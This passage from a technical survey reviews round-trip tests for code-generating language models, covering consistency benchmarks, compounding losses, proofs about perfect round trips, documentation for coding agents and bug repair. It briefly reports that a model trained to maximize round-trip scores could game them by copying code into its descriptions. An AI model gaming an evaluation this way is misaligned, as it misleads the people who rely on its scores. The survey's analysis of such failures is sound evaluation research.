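| Code Llama-Instruct 13B | 30.7% | 40.5% | 33.1% | 17.8% |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 27.0% | 20.9% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
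| StarChat-Beta 15B | 25.2% | 19.6% | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 24.5% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Code Llama 7B | 23.9% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 8.0% |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 17.8% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 4.9% |
| Code Llama-Instruct 7B | 16.0% | 17.8% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 11.0% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 3.7% |

StarChat-Beta had the largest relative drops. Its SSC5 was 78.0% below its pass@1, and its SC5 was 43.8% below its SC1. For GPT-4, the drops were 14.8% and 9.5%. Once a chain changes meaning, it counts as failed from then on, so SC5 can't be higher than SC1, and SSC5 can't be higher than pass@1. The size of the drops is therefore more informative than the fact that every model had them.

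Min and colleagues examined the chains that broke and identified three weaknesses in the models. They captured data types poorly. For example, one program checked that three inputs were all integers, but the description called them only "numbers". The models also missed logic that the code leaves implicit, such as a function returning −1 when it finds no even number. Finally, they were poor at predicting what code does when it runs, so a correct description often came with wrong input and output examples.

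### Do consistency and accuracy measure different things?

Min and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is distinct from accuracy, whereas Allamanis and colleagues cite a 0.96 correlation between RTC and pass@1 as support for their score. The best evidence for a distinction comes from comparing pairs of models. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only 3 points on pass@1 but by almost 26 on SC5. StarChat-Beta was more accurate than Code Llama-Instruct 7B on both benchmarks but less consistent on both. A much weaker example from Min and colleagues is that StarCoderBase 7B beat the 15B version on SSC5, because the margin on HumanEvalPlus was only 14 problems to 13.

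However, the IdentityChain scores correlate with accuracy almost as strongly as RTC does. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between pass@1 and SC1 is 0.94 on HumanEvalPlus and 0.95 on MBPP, and for SC5 it is 0.92 and 0.93. The two teams' data therefore agree, and the teams differ mostly in what they emphasize. As with RTC, the models differ so widely that the correlation can be high even if two similar models rank in opposite orders on consistency and accuracy, as GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo do.

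The picture is different for individual problems. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems, so GPT-4's results can be divided into the four cases:

| GPT-4 on HumanEvalPlus | Same meaning for five trips | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| First program right | 104 | 18 |
| First program wrong | 20 | 21 |

GPT-4 kept the meaning of 85% of its right programs and 49% of its wrong ones. On both benchmarks, all thirteen models were more consistent when their first program was right, probably because easy problems are easy in both directions. But in 38 of GPT-4's 163 cases, nearly a quarter, it was either right but inconsistent or wrong but consistent. So even if accuracy and consistency are highly correlated across models, consistency isn't a reliable sign that a particular program is right.

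RTC starts from correct code, so a model gets no credit for repeating its own mistake. IdentityChain's SC scores count such repeated mistakes as consistent, and they account for 20 of the 124 problems that make up GPT-4's SC5. RTC is therefore more closely tied to accuracy by design than SC is, and is more similar to SSC.

The methods also produce different absolute scores. Gemini Pro, the one model in both studies, had an SC1 of 44.2% and an RTC of 34.8%. It described its own programs in the SC1 study and human-written programs in the RTC study. Allamanis and colleagues also capped descriptions at 128 characters, while Min and colleagues let their open models write up to 512 tokens.

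A study of newer models found the same pattern with a different kind of consistency. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write several programs from the same description. They measured incoherence, the probability that two of these programs give different outputs for the same input. If each input has one right answer, at least one of two disagreeing programs must be wrong. The probability of a disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of the two programs' probabilities of being wrong:

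incoherence ≤ 2 × error

Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by pass@1, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. But disagreement revealed only about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. On the remaining third, the sampled programs all behaved alike even though some or all of them were wrong. Taking 50 samples per task instead of 10 raised the detection rate by only 8 percentage points.

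### How losses add up over repeated trips

If a model keeps a program's meaning with probability s on each trip, and the trips are independent, it keeps the meaning through n trips with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.9, the probability of keeping the meaning through five trips is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so a failure rate of 10% that may be tolerable for one trip grows to about 41% over five.

Real chains depart from this formula. GPT-4 had an SC1 of 84.0% on HumanEvalPlus, which would compound to about 42% over five independent trips, but its SC5 was 76.1%. One reason is that problems differ in difficulty, so the hard ones tend to fail early and those that remain are easier. Suppose a model never fails on half of the problems and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average for one trip is 90%, and after five trips it is still consistent on (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2 ≈ 66% of the problems, whereas compounding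 the average would give 59%.

The trips also aren't independent. The first description often removes whatever was unusual about a program, which makes the program easier to describe and rebuild on later trips. For example, a textbook median is much easier to describe and rebuild than a lower median. Min and colleagues found that most of the loss happened within three trips. Once a chain reaches a fixed point, it can't lose anything more. Other chains end in a loop. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites research in which repeated paraphrasing often settled into a two-step cycle and repeated refactoring made code alternate between a few variants.

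Losses can also speed up over repeated round trips. *ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) asked eight models to rewrite a program in a different way and then undo the change, up to three times in a row. For example, a model might replace multiplication with repeated addition and then restore it. LLaMA-3.1-8B's BLEU score, which compared the programs' outputs, fell from 69.4 after one round trip to 42.9 after two and 11.7 after three. If the loss had continued at the first trip's rate, the score after three would have been about 33. The larger LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 58.3 after two trips to 61.2 after three. Hong and colleagues suggest that it may have repaired earlier bugs, but with only ten starting problems the rise could easily be noise. IdentityChain wouldn't count such a recovery, because it requires the meaning to stay the same throughout.

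Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, can also become less accurate as they go. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long tasks to 0.44 in the last third. Those tasks involved making decisions rather than translating back and forth, so they are only loosely comparable to round trips.

### Longer chains with newer models

The largest study of repeated round trips, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), uses edits instead of descriptions. It tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, using pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. Each step takes place in a new session. Unlike a short description, the intermediate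 files can hold everything needed to restore the original, so a perfect model would lose nothing.

After ten round trips, GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost about 25% of the content on average. These models now have newer successors, but they are far more capable than the ones in the IdentityChain study. Their losses slowed with repeated trips. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 after one round trip. Losing the same share on every trip would have left it at about 56 after ten, but it scored 71.5. Its score kept falling, though, and reached 58.7 after fifty trips in a separate run.

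These averages hide sudden failures. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, while other trips were almost perfect. A model's score after one trip is also a poor predictor of its score after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after one trip, but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten.

Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after ten trips. This suggests that models from 2025 and 2026 can repeatedly restructure Python code and restore it with little loss. It doesn't show that they could do the same through a short description, which may leave out some of the information.

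A process that keeps information intact also keeps the mistakes in it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested chains of models that pass a message along. Strong models showed no cumulative drift, while a weak model's results varied much more with the format of the message. An error planted in the weak model's chains survived to the end in 83–100% of them, depending on the format. Those chains were consistent but wrong, as in the earlier case, except that the mistake came from outside.

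### Running code forward and backward

In RoundTripCodeEval (RTCE), the description-free test by Maveli and colleagues, models work through four lossless compression methods without running any code. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into a list of runs (three a's, then one b). The others are LZW, which builds a dictionary of repeated strings; arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1; and Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes.

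For each of 250 inputs, the model compresses the text when given the compression code, and decompresses the result when given the decompression code. It then repeats both tasks given only the code for the opposite operation, which it has to invert. An answer must match the correct one exactly, apart from a small tolerance for decimals.

Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters, but no frontier models. The best was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The table gives the share of inputs for which at least one of its five attempts was right, before and after fine-tuning.

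| Method | Compress, given compressor | Compress, given decompressor | Decompress, given decompressor | Decompress, given compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% → 80.0% | 66.8% → 86.0% | 53.2% → 76.5% | 61.2% → 86.0% |
| LZW | 18.0% → 87.5% | 18.7% → 87.5% | 12.6% → 62.5% | 15.4% → 62.5% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% → 78.6% | 41.6% → 84.6% | 2.3% → 30.8% | 2.9% → 23.1% |
| Huffman | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 7.9% → 35.0% | 11.1% → 50.0% |

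None of the 15 models compressed any text correctly with Huffman coding, which requires counting the characters, building a tree from the counts and then writing out the codes. Models with up to 3.8 billion parameters scored close to zero on nearly everything.

Maveli and colleagues report that models often pass individual tasks but fail the combined round trip, and they conclude that the models lack the internal coherence to reason in both directions. But the scores in the table measure accuracy. They compare each answer with the correct one, so a model that was consistently wrong would get no credit. The scores also fit a simpler explanation at least as well. Before fine-tuning, QwQ-32B did at least as well when it had to invert the code as when it was given the right code, so its main difficulty was apparently keeping track of a long calculation. It may also have recognized these well-known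 algorithms and not needed to invert anything.

The team tried two remedies. One was self-reflection, in which the model criticized and revised its own answer for up to two rounds. On arithmetic coding, the first round helped, especially on the inverted tasks, and the second added little. Even the first gain may be overstated, because the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

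For fine-tuning, they recorded each algorithm's steps on 87 to 98 inputs per method, had another model turn the records into written reasoning, and trained QwQ-32B on the result. They describe the improvements as modest, yet accuracy on LZW compression rose from 18.0% to 87.5%. The test sets seem to have been very small, since a score such as the 30.8% for arithmetic decompression matches 4 correct answers out of 13. Fine-tuning probably helped a lot on some tasks, but these numbers are too rough to show how much, or whether the remaining gaps between compression and decompression are as large as they look.

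## What a successful round trip proves

When regenerated code passes the tests, the natural conclusion is that the description was faithful, meaning that it says accurately and completely what the original code does. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The equivalence check is right, so the two programs really do the same thing.
2. The regenerator learned what to write from the description, and not from the surrounding code, its memory or a lucky guess.
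3. The regenerator understood the description as other readers would.

A pass looks the same whether or not these premises hold.

### A theorem about perfect round trips

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, proved a formal version of the inference to justify using round trips to select training data for Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. They treat programs that behave alike as the same program, and descriptions that mean the same as the same description. Their starting assumption, which they call NL-Code Deterministic Equivalence, has two parts, for every program f and description l:

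- If the describer always produces l from f, so that Pr(l | f) = 1, then l is a correct description of f.
- If the regenerator always produces f from l, so that Pr(f | l) = 1, then f is a correct implementation of l.

Let Y be a randomly drawn program, X its description, and Y′ the program regenerated from X. The theorem is that if Y′ is equivalent to Y with probability 1, then X correctly describes Y and Y′ correctly implements X, also with probability 1.

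The proof uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. The regenerator sees only X, so Y′ can't contain more information about Y than X does:

I(Y; Y′) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Y′ always matches Y, then Y′ identifies the program Y, so X must identify it too. This means two different programs can't share a description.

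A successful round trip shows only that the description identifies the program, which a serial number could do without saying what the program does. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a describer that calls every multiplier an adder and every adder a multiplier, paired with a regenerator that makes the same swap in reverse. Every round trip succeeds even though every description is wrong. The starting assumption excludes such models, because under it a regenerator that always writes an adder from "design a multiplier" would have to be right.

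The theorem is valid, but it follows from the assumption about the regenerator alone, and that assumption already contains most of its conclusion. If round trips never fail, the regenerator must write the original program every time it receives one of that program's descriptions. Under the assumption, any program that the regenerator writes every time is correct.

Real models don't meet the theorem's conditions. No finite number of round trips can establish a probability of 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee for 99%. It is also doubtful that a consistent regenerator is a correct one. Zhu and colleagues argue that better models more reliably turn a precise description into the same function, but that could consistently be the wrong function, as it sometimes was for the models in Valentin and colleagues' study of incoherence.

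In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) analyze a similar check without requiring certainty. They assume that each description fits only one program, up to equivalence, and that the model usually writes its most likely program. Their upper limit on the chance of accepting a mismatched description and program is at least c₀, the probability that the model's most likely program for the wrong description matches the code anyway. They assume that c₀ is close to zero. Shared misreadings and good guesses both raise it, so how much a pass proves depends on how common they are.

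### How a bad description can pass

The easiest way to pass a round-trip test is to copy the code into the description. Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model that ignored its instructions and did this could get a perfect score. They consider this unlikely with ordinary training, but say it could arise if models were trained to maximize round-trip correctness (RTC). A copy is faithful in the sense that it loses nothing, but it gives no evidence of whether the model can describe code.

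Length caps make copying harder, but complicated code may need a long description. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* measures density, the number of tokens in the description divided by the number in the code. Across its eleven files, density had a correlation of 0.88 with fidelity, the share of the original tests that the regenerated code passed. The only file the model regenerated perfectly had a description with 57% more tokens than the code. A strict cap would therefore have penalized complete descriptions as well as copies. It might also allow a short line-by-line paraphrase, such as "sort the values, then return the item at position (n − 1) // 2".

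A describer and regenerator can also share a private convention or a misreading. For example, both might use "median" to mean the lower middle value. The round trip then preserves the function, but a programmer who reads the description will probably write a different one. Using a different model as the regenerator should expose conventions peculiar to one model, but it won't expose misreadings that many models picked up from similar training data. A weaker regenerator will also fail on some good descriptions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that in machine translation, too, round trips are not always a reliable guide to whether the first translation was right.

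A model may be able to regenerate the code from the surrounding file alone, in which case the description hardly matters. Forward lift detects this on average, but it can't establish that a particular description is accurate. A partly wrong description can also score well if the surrounding code makes up for the error, as in the more-itertools example.

The describer can also receive too much information. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *claimcheck* using formal specifications, which state in a machine-checkable language what a program must guarantee. One model translated a specification into English, and another compared the translation with the original human requirement. When the first model could also see the requirement, the share of mismatched pairs that the system caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language. This was probably because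 the model repeated the requirement instead of describing the actual specification. Comments in ordinary code could have the same effect, as a function name did in the IdentityChain study. Removing comments and names would reduce the problem but would also remove information that a human describer would normally use.

Memory is another source of false passes. If a description mentions a famous library, the regenerator may recall the library's code and fill in whatever the description omits. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* checked for word-for-word recitation and found none in its eleven files, but this check doesn't detect a model that remembers what the code does and writes it differently. The files all come from SymPy, a popular public mathematics library, and belong to a benchmark that developers commonly try to keep out of training data. Removing the benchmark problems doesn't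 necessarily remove every copy of SymPy. Memory can also cause false failures. With widely copied files outside the benchmark, the model sometimes refused to write anything once it recognized the source.

Testing on code published after the model's training would be safer, until newer models train on that code too. Researchers could also change what the original program does, so that a memorized copy of the original would fail.

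### Good guesses and weak tests

A vague description can pass because the regenerator guesses the missing part correctly. Sun and colleagues showed how common this was with GPT-4 in 2023. They wrote 60 textbook programs in Dafny, a language with built-in tools for proving programs correct, and made versions in which the docstring and the code no longer matched. GPT-4 then wrote code from each docstring, and the pair passed if the new code gave the same outputs as the paired code on five inputs.

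| Docstring | Code | Passed on one try | Passed on at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Original | 82% | 93% |
| Made stronger or weaker | Original | 35% | 38% |
| Made weaker, along with the formal specification | Original | 48% | 70% |
| Correct | Altered | 3% | 8% |

GPT-4 reproduced the original program from almost half of the weakened docstrings in the third row, but almost never reproduced altered code from a normal docstring. This suggests that it often defaulted to the familiar textbook program, although the two kinds of alteration were different and five inputs are a weak test. Sun and colleagues' full procedure rejected all 240 altered examples, but it combined six checks, including formal proofs.

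One remedy is to regenerate the code several times and require every attempt to pass, since a vague description may produce different code each time. Requiring only one success in ten attempts makes the test easier to pass, and in the third row it raised the pass rate from 48% to 70%. Repetition doesn't help when the model makes the same guess every time. For example, "Returns the median" will probably pass every time if the original is the textbook version. That description may not even be flawed, since most programmers would fill the gap in the same way.

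The same description is inadequate for the lower-median function, but it passes if all the tests use odd-length lists. Adding an even-length list such as [1, 2, 3, 4] would fix this suite.

Finding the missing case is much harder in complicated programs. Zhu and colleagues' equivalence check for circuits runs at least 100 random input sequences of 1,000 steps each. When they had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into circuits whose output depends on earlier inputs, the check caught only 65% of them, and tests written by DeepSeek-V3 caught 40%. The true detection rate could be higher, because some of the inserted errors may not have changed the circuit's behavior, but a pass is still far from proof of equivalence.

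*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses the weakness of round trips to evaluate test suites. A model describes a function's general purpose without the implementation details, and a model then writes a new version from that description. The new version is a mutant, an altered program that a good test suite should distinguish from the original. If the mutant behaves differently from the original but still passes the tests, the suite needs another test.

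### What a failure shows

A failed round trip doesn't show which step went wrong. The description may be wrong, the regenerator may have misread a good description or written faulty code, or the check may have rejected a correct program.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 60 correct docstrings failed on the first try, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* similarly found that most files with a fidelity of zero had a syntax error or couldn't be imported after being regenerated. Other parts of the library import these files, so one mistake could stop every test from running, however good the description was.

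Sometimes the original code is at fault. Zhu and colleagues found a Verilog module on GitHub called `div_unsigned` that listed its inputs and outputs but contained no working code, only comments left by a design tool. DeepSeek-V3 described it as a 32-bit divider with an 11-stage pipeline, which is probably what the module was meant to be, though the code doesn't implement it. A divider built from that description wouldn't match the empty module.

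Replacing one part at a time can help locate the fault. If several capable regenerators fail on a description but succeed with a careful human description of the same code, the fault is probably in the first description. However, a person has to write the second description, and round trips are supposed to avoid human work.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then used a solver to check whether the two logical versions were equivalent. When the versions weren't equivalent, they used a model to look for the first translation that had changed the meaning.

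GPT-5.2 attributed 84% of the failures on traffic rules and 96% of those on wildlife rules to the first translation. Its prompt included an instruction to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers removed that instruction, the shares fell to 9% and 16% for the same failures, so the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 attributed the failures more evenly across the translations and agreed with a human on 7 of 11, compared with about 4 expected from guessing.

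Claude's diagnoses were still useful for repairs. Fixing the translation it identified as faulty raised the share of traffic rules that passed from 45% to 85%, compared with 67% for fixing one at random. However, the repairs aimed only to make the two logical versions agree. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second logical version will both lack it, and the check will pass. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore call agreement necessary but not sufficient.

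A round trip can fail even if the first translation was right, because a later translation can cause the failure. The human judged the first translation faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that passed and 8 of the 11 that failed. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, and the human was one of the researchers.

Another option is to ask a model whether the description matches the code, without regenerating the code. A mismatch could then be attributed directly to the description. The evidence for this direct comparison is mixed. Amster and colleagues found that translating a specification into English first improved average accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs by 8.2 to 9.8 points over a direct comparison. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the gain shrank to less than a point once the direct comparison had the same guidance, although that judge also saw the specification. They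 also cite *Mathesis*, a 2025 study in which the direct comparison did better.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

A pass is evidence of faithfulness if faithful descriptions pass more often than flawed ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of a model's descriptions are faithful. Faithful descriptions pass with probability 0.8 and flawed ones with probability 0.15. Out of 1,000 descriptions:

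| Description | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Flawed | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Of the 540 descriptions that pass, 480 are faithful, so a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 60% to about 89%. Of the 460 that fail, 120 (about 26%) are faithful. Discarding every failure would therefore lose a fifth of the faithful descriptions.

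This result depends on how often the describer is faithful. If only 20% of its descriptions were faithful, a pass would raise the probability that a description is faithful to 57%. The result also depends on how often flawed descriptions pass, and the assumed rate of 0.15 may be too low. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, 82% of correct docstrings and 48% of weakened ones passed in one try. At those rates, a pass would raise the probability from 60% to only 72%, and about 35% of the descriptions that failed would be faithful.

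A better regenerator can make a pass less informative. Suppose it raises the pass rate for faithful descriptions from 0.8 to 0.95, but guesses so well that flawed descriptions pass half the time. A description that passes then has a 74% chance of being faithful, down from 89%. Failures become more informative, since only 13% of the descriptions that fail are faithful.

Requiring a second regenerator to also pass would raise the original 89% to about 98% if the two results were independent among faithful descriptions and among flawed ones. If both models make the same guesses and their code is checked with the same weak tests, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

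## What gets lost and changed on the way

Comparing the original code with the regenerated code can also show which details a model leaves out of its descriptions and what it writes in their place. The most detailed evidence on descriptions comes from *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (September 2026). Arman and Molybog ran round trips on whole files, then tested whether the descriptions helped coding agents edit software projects.

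### Whole files

In their setup, the describer gets one source file but not its tests. The regenerator gets the description, the rest of the package, and a list of the public names the new file must define. Gemini 3.5 Flash did both jobs, three times for each file. On average, the regenerated code passed 32% of the original tests.

| File | Lines | Density | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 48 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
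| point | 1,376 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| unitsystem | 205 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| unitsystem_v2 | 205 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| homomorphisms | 549 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| ast | 1,869 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| lambdify | 1,402 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| symbol | 925 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| pycode | 642 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| gamma matrices | 716 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| rings | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Eleven files from one project is a very small sample, and two of them look like versions of the same module. The scores are also noisy, even at temperature zero. The three runs of unitsystem_v2 have a standard deviation of 0.54, which is only possible if they scored about 0, 0.83 and 1.

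The correlation of 0.88 between density and fidelity has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.59 to 0.97. Thin descriptions are probably a problem in themselves, because the correlation is still about 0.85 when file length is held constant. Longer files got thinner descriptions and are presumably harder to rebuild, but length alone has a correlation of only −0.54 with fidelity.

The files come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real GitHub issues. The paper gives the size of Verified as 2,294 tasks, but SWE-bench lists that number for the full benchmark and 500 for Verified. The error doesn't affect the scores and would matter only if Arman and Molybog had drawn files from the full benchmark, which would weaken their protection against memorized code.

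Descriptions that failed had often left out a small detail, such as an exact string that a test checks for, an import that the code needs, or a requirement that an object must not change once it exists. The description of `contains`, the only file that was regenerated perfectly every time, gives the exact wording of an error message and the position of an argument in a list.

Documentation for human readers rarely goes into that much detail. Arman and Molybog also tried OpenWiki, LangChain's tool for writing documentation for coding agents. On three files from an earlier version of their benchmark, code regenerated from OpenWiki's text had fidelity scores of 0, 0.67 and 0, compared with 0.73, 1.00 and 0.85 for code regenerated from their own descriptions. In one of the failures, OpenWiki described the public functions clearly but omitted a private helper that the tests import, so no test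 could run.

### Completeness and length

A denser description usually has both more facts and more words. To separate their effects, Arman and Molybog used a task in which a model must return five configuration values that appear only in the description. When the description contained one, three or five of the values, the model returned that many. A 38-word description and a 664-word description with the same five values worked equally well, even for a model with only 4 billion parameters.

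They then made the task harder by using 28 settings with confusingly similar names, such as `max_retries` and `connection_max_retries`. The short description scored perfectly and the long one scored zero. The long one had explained each setting in words without giving its exact name. Once they added the names, it did as well as the short one despite its filler, which suggests that the missing names caused the failure rather than the length.

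The paper concludes that a description's completeness matters and its length hardly does. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that padding does little harm to a description that already has everything the task needs. The result for completeness was close to guaranteed, because a lookup task can't succeed without the fact to look up. As for length, 664 words is not long for a current model. It also doesn't follow that a complete description can be short. In the round trips, every file with fidelity above 0.6 had a description more than half as long as its code.

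### Optimizing the describer's prompt

Arman and Molybog next used the round trip to improve the describer's instructions. They scored each prompt with this formula:

J = mean fidelity − 0.1 × (mean words per description / 300)

An extra 300 words therefore lowers J as much as failing another tenth of the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the current prompt with its fidelity and length and wrote a new version, which replaced the old one if J went up. On the three training files, fidelity rose to 1.0, and then the descriptions got shorter. On two held-out files, fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0 and the descriptions also got shorter. Three separate runs all reached full fidelity on the training files, but with five files in total this is only a proof of concept.

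The final prompt requires the describer to list every import, give the exact values of constants, cover private functions, and state each function's signature, default values, and conditions for every return value and exception. These instructions closely match the failures that Arman and Molybog had found by hand but not shown to the optimizer.

The prompt also excludes conceptual overviews and design rationale from the description. This follows naturally from the scoring, because explaining why a function exists doesn't help the code pass its tests and adds words, which the formula penalizes.

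### With and without the source code

The optimized descriptions greatly helped an agent fix code it couldn't see. Gemini 3.5 Flash received the text of a GitHub issue and had to write the whole corrected file. It passed an average of 8% of the tests with the issue alone, 21% when it also had a description from the original prompt, and 71% when the description came from the optimized prompt.

The optimized descriptions did best on nine of the eleven files in the paper's table, although its text reports ten. On rings, the longest file, the issue alone did better (0.33 against 0.09). Symbol, pycode and gamma matrices, which had a fidelity of zero in the first experiment, all reached at least 0.95. Their earlier failures evidently came from the prompt, not from a limit on what English can convey about code.

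But the benefit disappeared when the model could read the source, as coding agents normally can. On 58 tasks from several projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 with the issue alone and 29 with a description added. It solved one task only with the description and five only without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

These descriptions were only about 80 words long, so the result is weak evidence about the full-length ones that worked so well without the source. Full-length descriptions did no better in two smaller experiments by Arman and Molybog. Qwen 3.6 solved 11 of 43 tasks with them and 14 without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 4 of 15 with them and 9 without. This may be because a complete description encourages the agent to rewrite a file that needs only a small fix.

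They also argue that their setup could have detected a real benefit, because notes from earlier related tasks had helped in another run. This is weak support, since the notes helped with only one extra task (15 out of 29 instead of 14). Still, no experiment with the source present showed a gain of more than one task. This makes sense, because a description good enough to rebuild a file mostly repeats the file's contents. A description could be more useful when a project is too large for the agent to read.

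### Behavior and intent

Descriptions did help in one case where the agent could read the code. Arman and Molybog wrote a small access-control program that applies the first matching rule in a list. The intended policy, which appears nowhere in the code, is to apply rules by priority and to let a denial win when priorities are equal. Suppose the first rule lets all staff in, and a later rule with higher priority keeps out Bob, who is on the staff. The code lets Bob in, which violates the policy.

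Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, was asked to add a method that follows the policy. It succeeded in all four attempts with a hand-written description, but failed all four without documentation and failed every time with OpenWiki's documentation. That documentation correctly stated that the program handles rules in the order given and ignores priority, but no tool could have found the policy in the code.

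A round trip would reverse this ranking. A model regenerating the code from OpenWiki's text would probably write a program that behaves like the original, while one working from the hand-written policy would write a program that behaves differently whenever the rules are out of order. As with the empty divider module, a description of what the code should do fails the round trip, even when it is what a programmer needs.

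Models often describe what code is meant to do, even when the code does something else. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* by making small changes to programs. A model described each program before and after the change, and a researcher checked whether the descriptions reflected the change. The team chose not to regenerate code from the descriptions, because errors in that step could hide such small differences.

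In one test, a function was changed to return the last element of a heap (a partly sorted list that keeps its smallest item first) instead of the first. GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest element. In another, a division in a standard formula was replaced with a multiplication, and GPT-4 still described a division. Other descriptions were accurate but too general to mention the changed part.

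Descriptions by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed 76.5% of the changes in single functions but only 17.3% in multithreaded programs. Of 150 changes to short human-written programs, GPT-4's descriptions revealed 49.3% and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. GPT-5.2 wasn't tested on the more complicated programs. Nearly half of the GPT-5.2 descriptions that revealed a change also identified the code as wrong. That helps a programmer, but it leaves unclear whether a model regenerating the code from the description should reproduce the mistake or correct it.

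### Round trips that remove bugs

If a description states what faulty code was meant to do, code regenerated from it may no longer have the fault. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested this as a way to fix bugs. A model wrote a comment describing a faulty Java function, then wrote the function again from the comment and the signature. The prompts contained no mention of a bug. The model generated ten candidate programs for each bug, two from each of five descriptions, and a bug counted as fixed if at least one candidate passed all the tests.

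| Benchmark | Bugs | Fixed by GPT-3.5 | Fixed by GPT-4o-mini | Fixed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java | 164 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30 | 33 | 27 |
| Defects4J 1.2 | 130 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Defects4J 2.0 | 89 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

HumanEval-Java consists of HumanEval solutions with bugs that researchers inserted, and QuixBugs consists of faulty versions of classic algorithms. Human reviewers found correct GPT-4 fixes for 97 of the 100 bugs in HumanEval-Java. Defects4J contains bugs from real projects, and GPT-4 fixed 24 of 219 (11%).

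Models trained specifically for repair usually did better than the same models using round trips. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter InCoder fixed 70 of the HumanEval-Java bugs after repair training, compared with 41 across ten runs of round trips. But across all four benchmarks, round trips fixed 46 bugs that the repair-trained models missed. Round trips might therefore be useful as one repair method among several, although they also tend to replace the programmer's style and comments.

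Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues explain the repairs as regression toward the mean. Code patterns that are written often are mostly free of bugs, and models tend to reproduce frequent patterns, so each translation should move the program toward a common, correct version. They also found that the intermediate language has to differ enough from the original, since translation into another programming language mostly kept the variable names and the bug. The small model CodeT5 fixed one HumanEval-Java bug through C# and four through English, a difference in the expected direction but based on very little data.

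Some of the repairs could simply come from the function's signature, which the regenerator receives along with the description. A name like `largest_prime_factor` is already a fairly complete specification, and StarCoderBase described that method only as returning the largest prime factor of the number. Finding out how much the descriptions contributed would have required measuring forward lift, which none of the study's five research questions covers.

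The scoring also favors varied output. GPT-3.5 fixed 39 of the HumanEval-Java bugs at a temperature of 0 and 84 at a temperature of 1. Low temperatures favor the most likely output, so the increase suggests that the most typical program was often wrong, and that many repairs came from generating different programs and using the tests to select one. The vast majority of failed candidates were far from correct, passing less than 10% of the tests.

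Function names could also mislead the models. Some regenerated versions of `correct_parenthesis` checked several kinds of brackets, although the original handled only round ones. For `smallest_change`, which counts the changes needed to make a list read the same in both directions, InCoder's description didn't capture what the function does. The regenerated function has a counter called `coins`, so the model had apparently taken "change" to mean money. The code still happens to count the mismatched pairs correctly.

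### Round trips that add bugs

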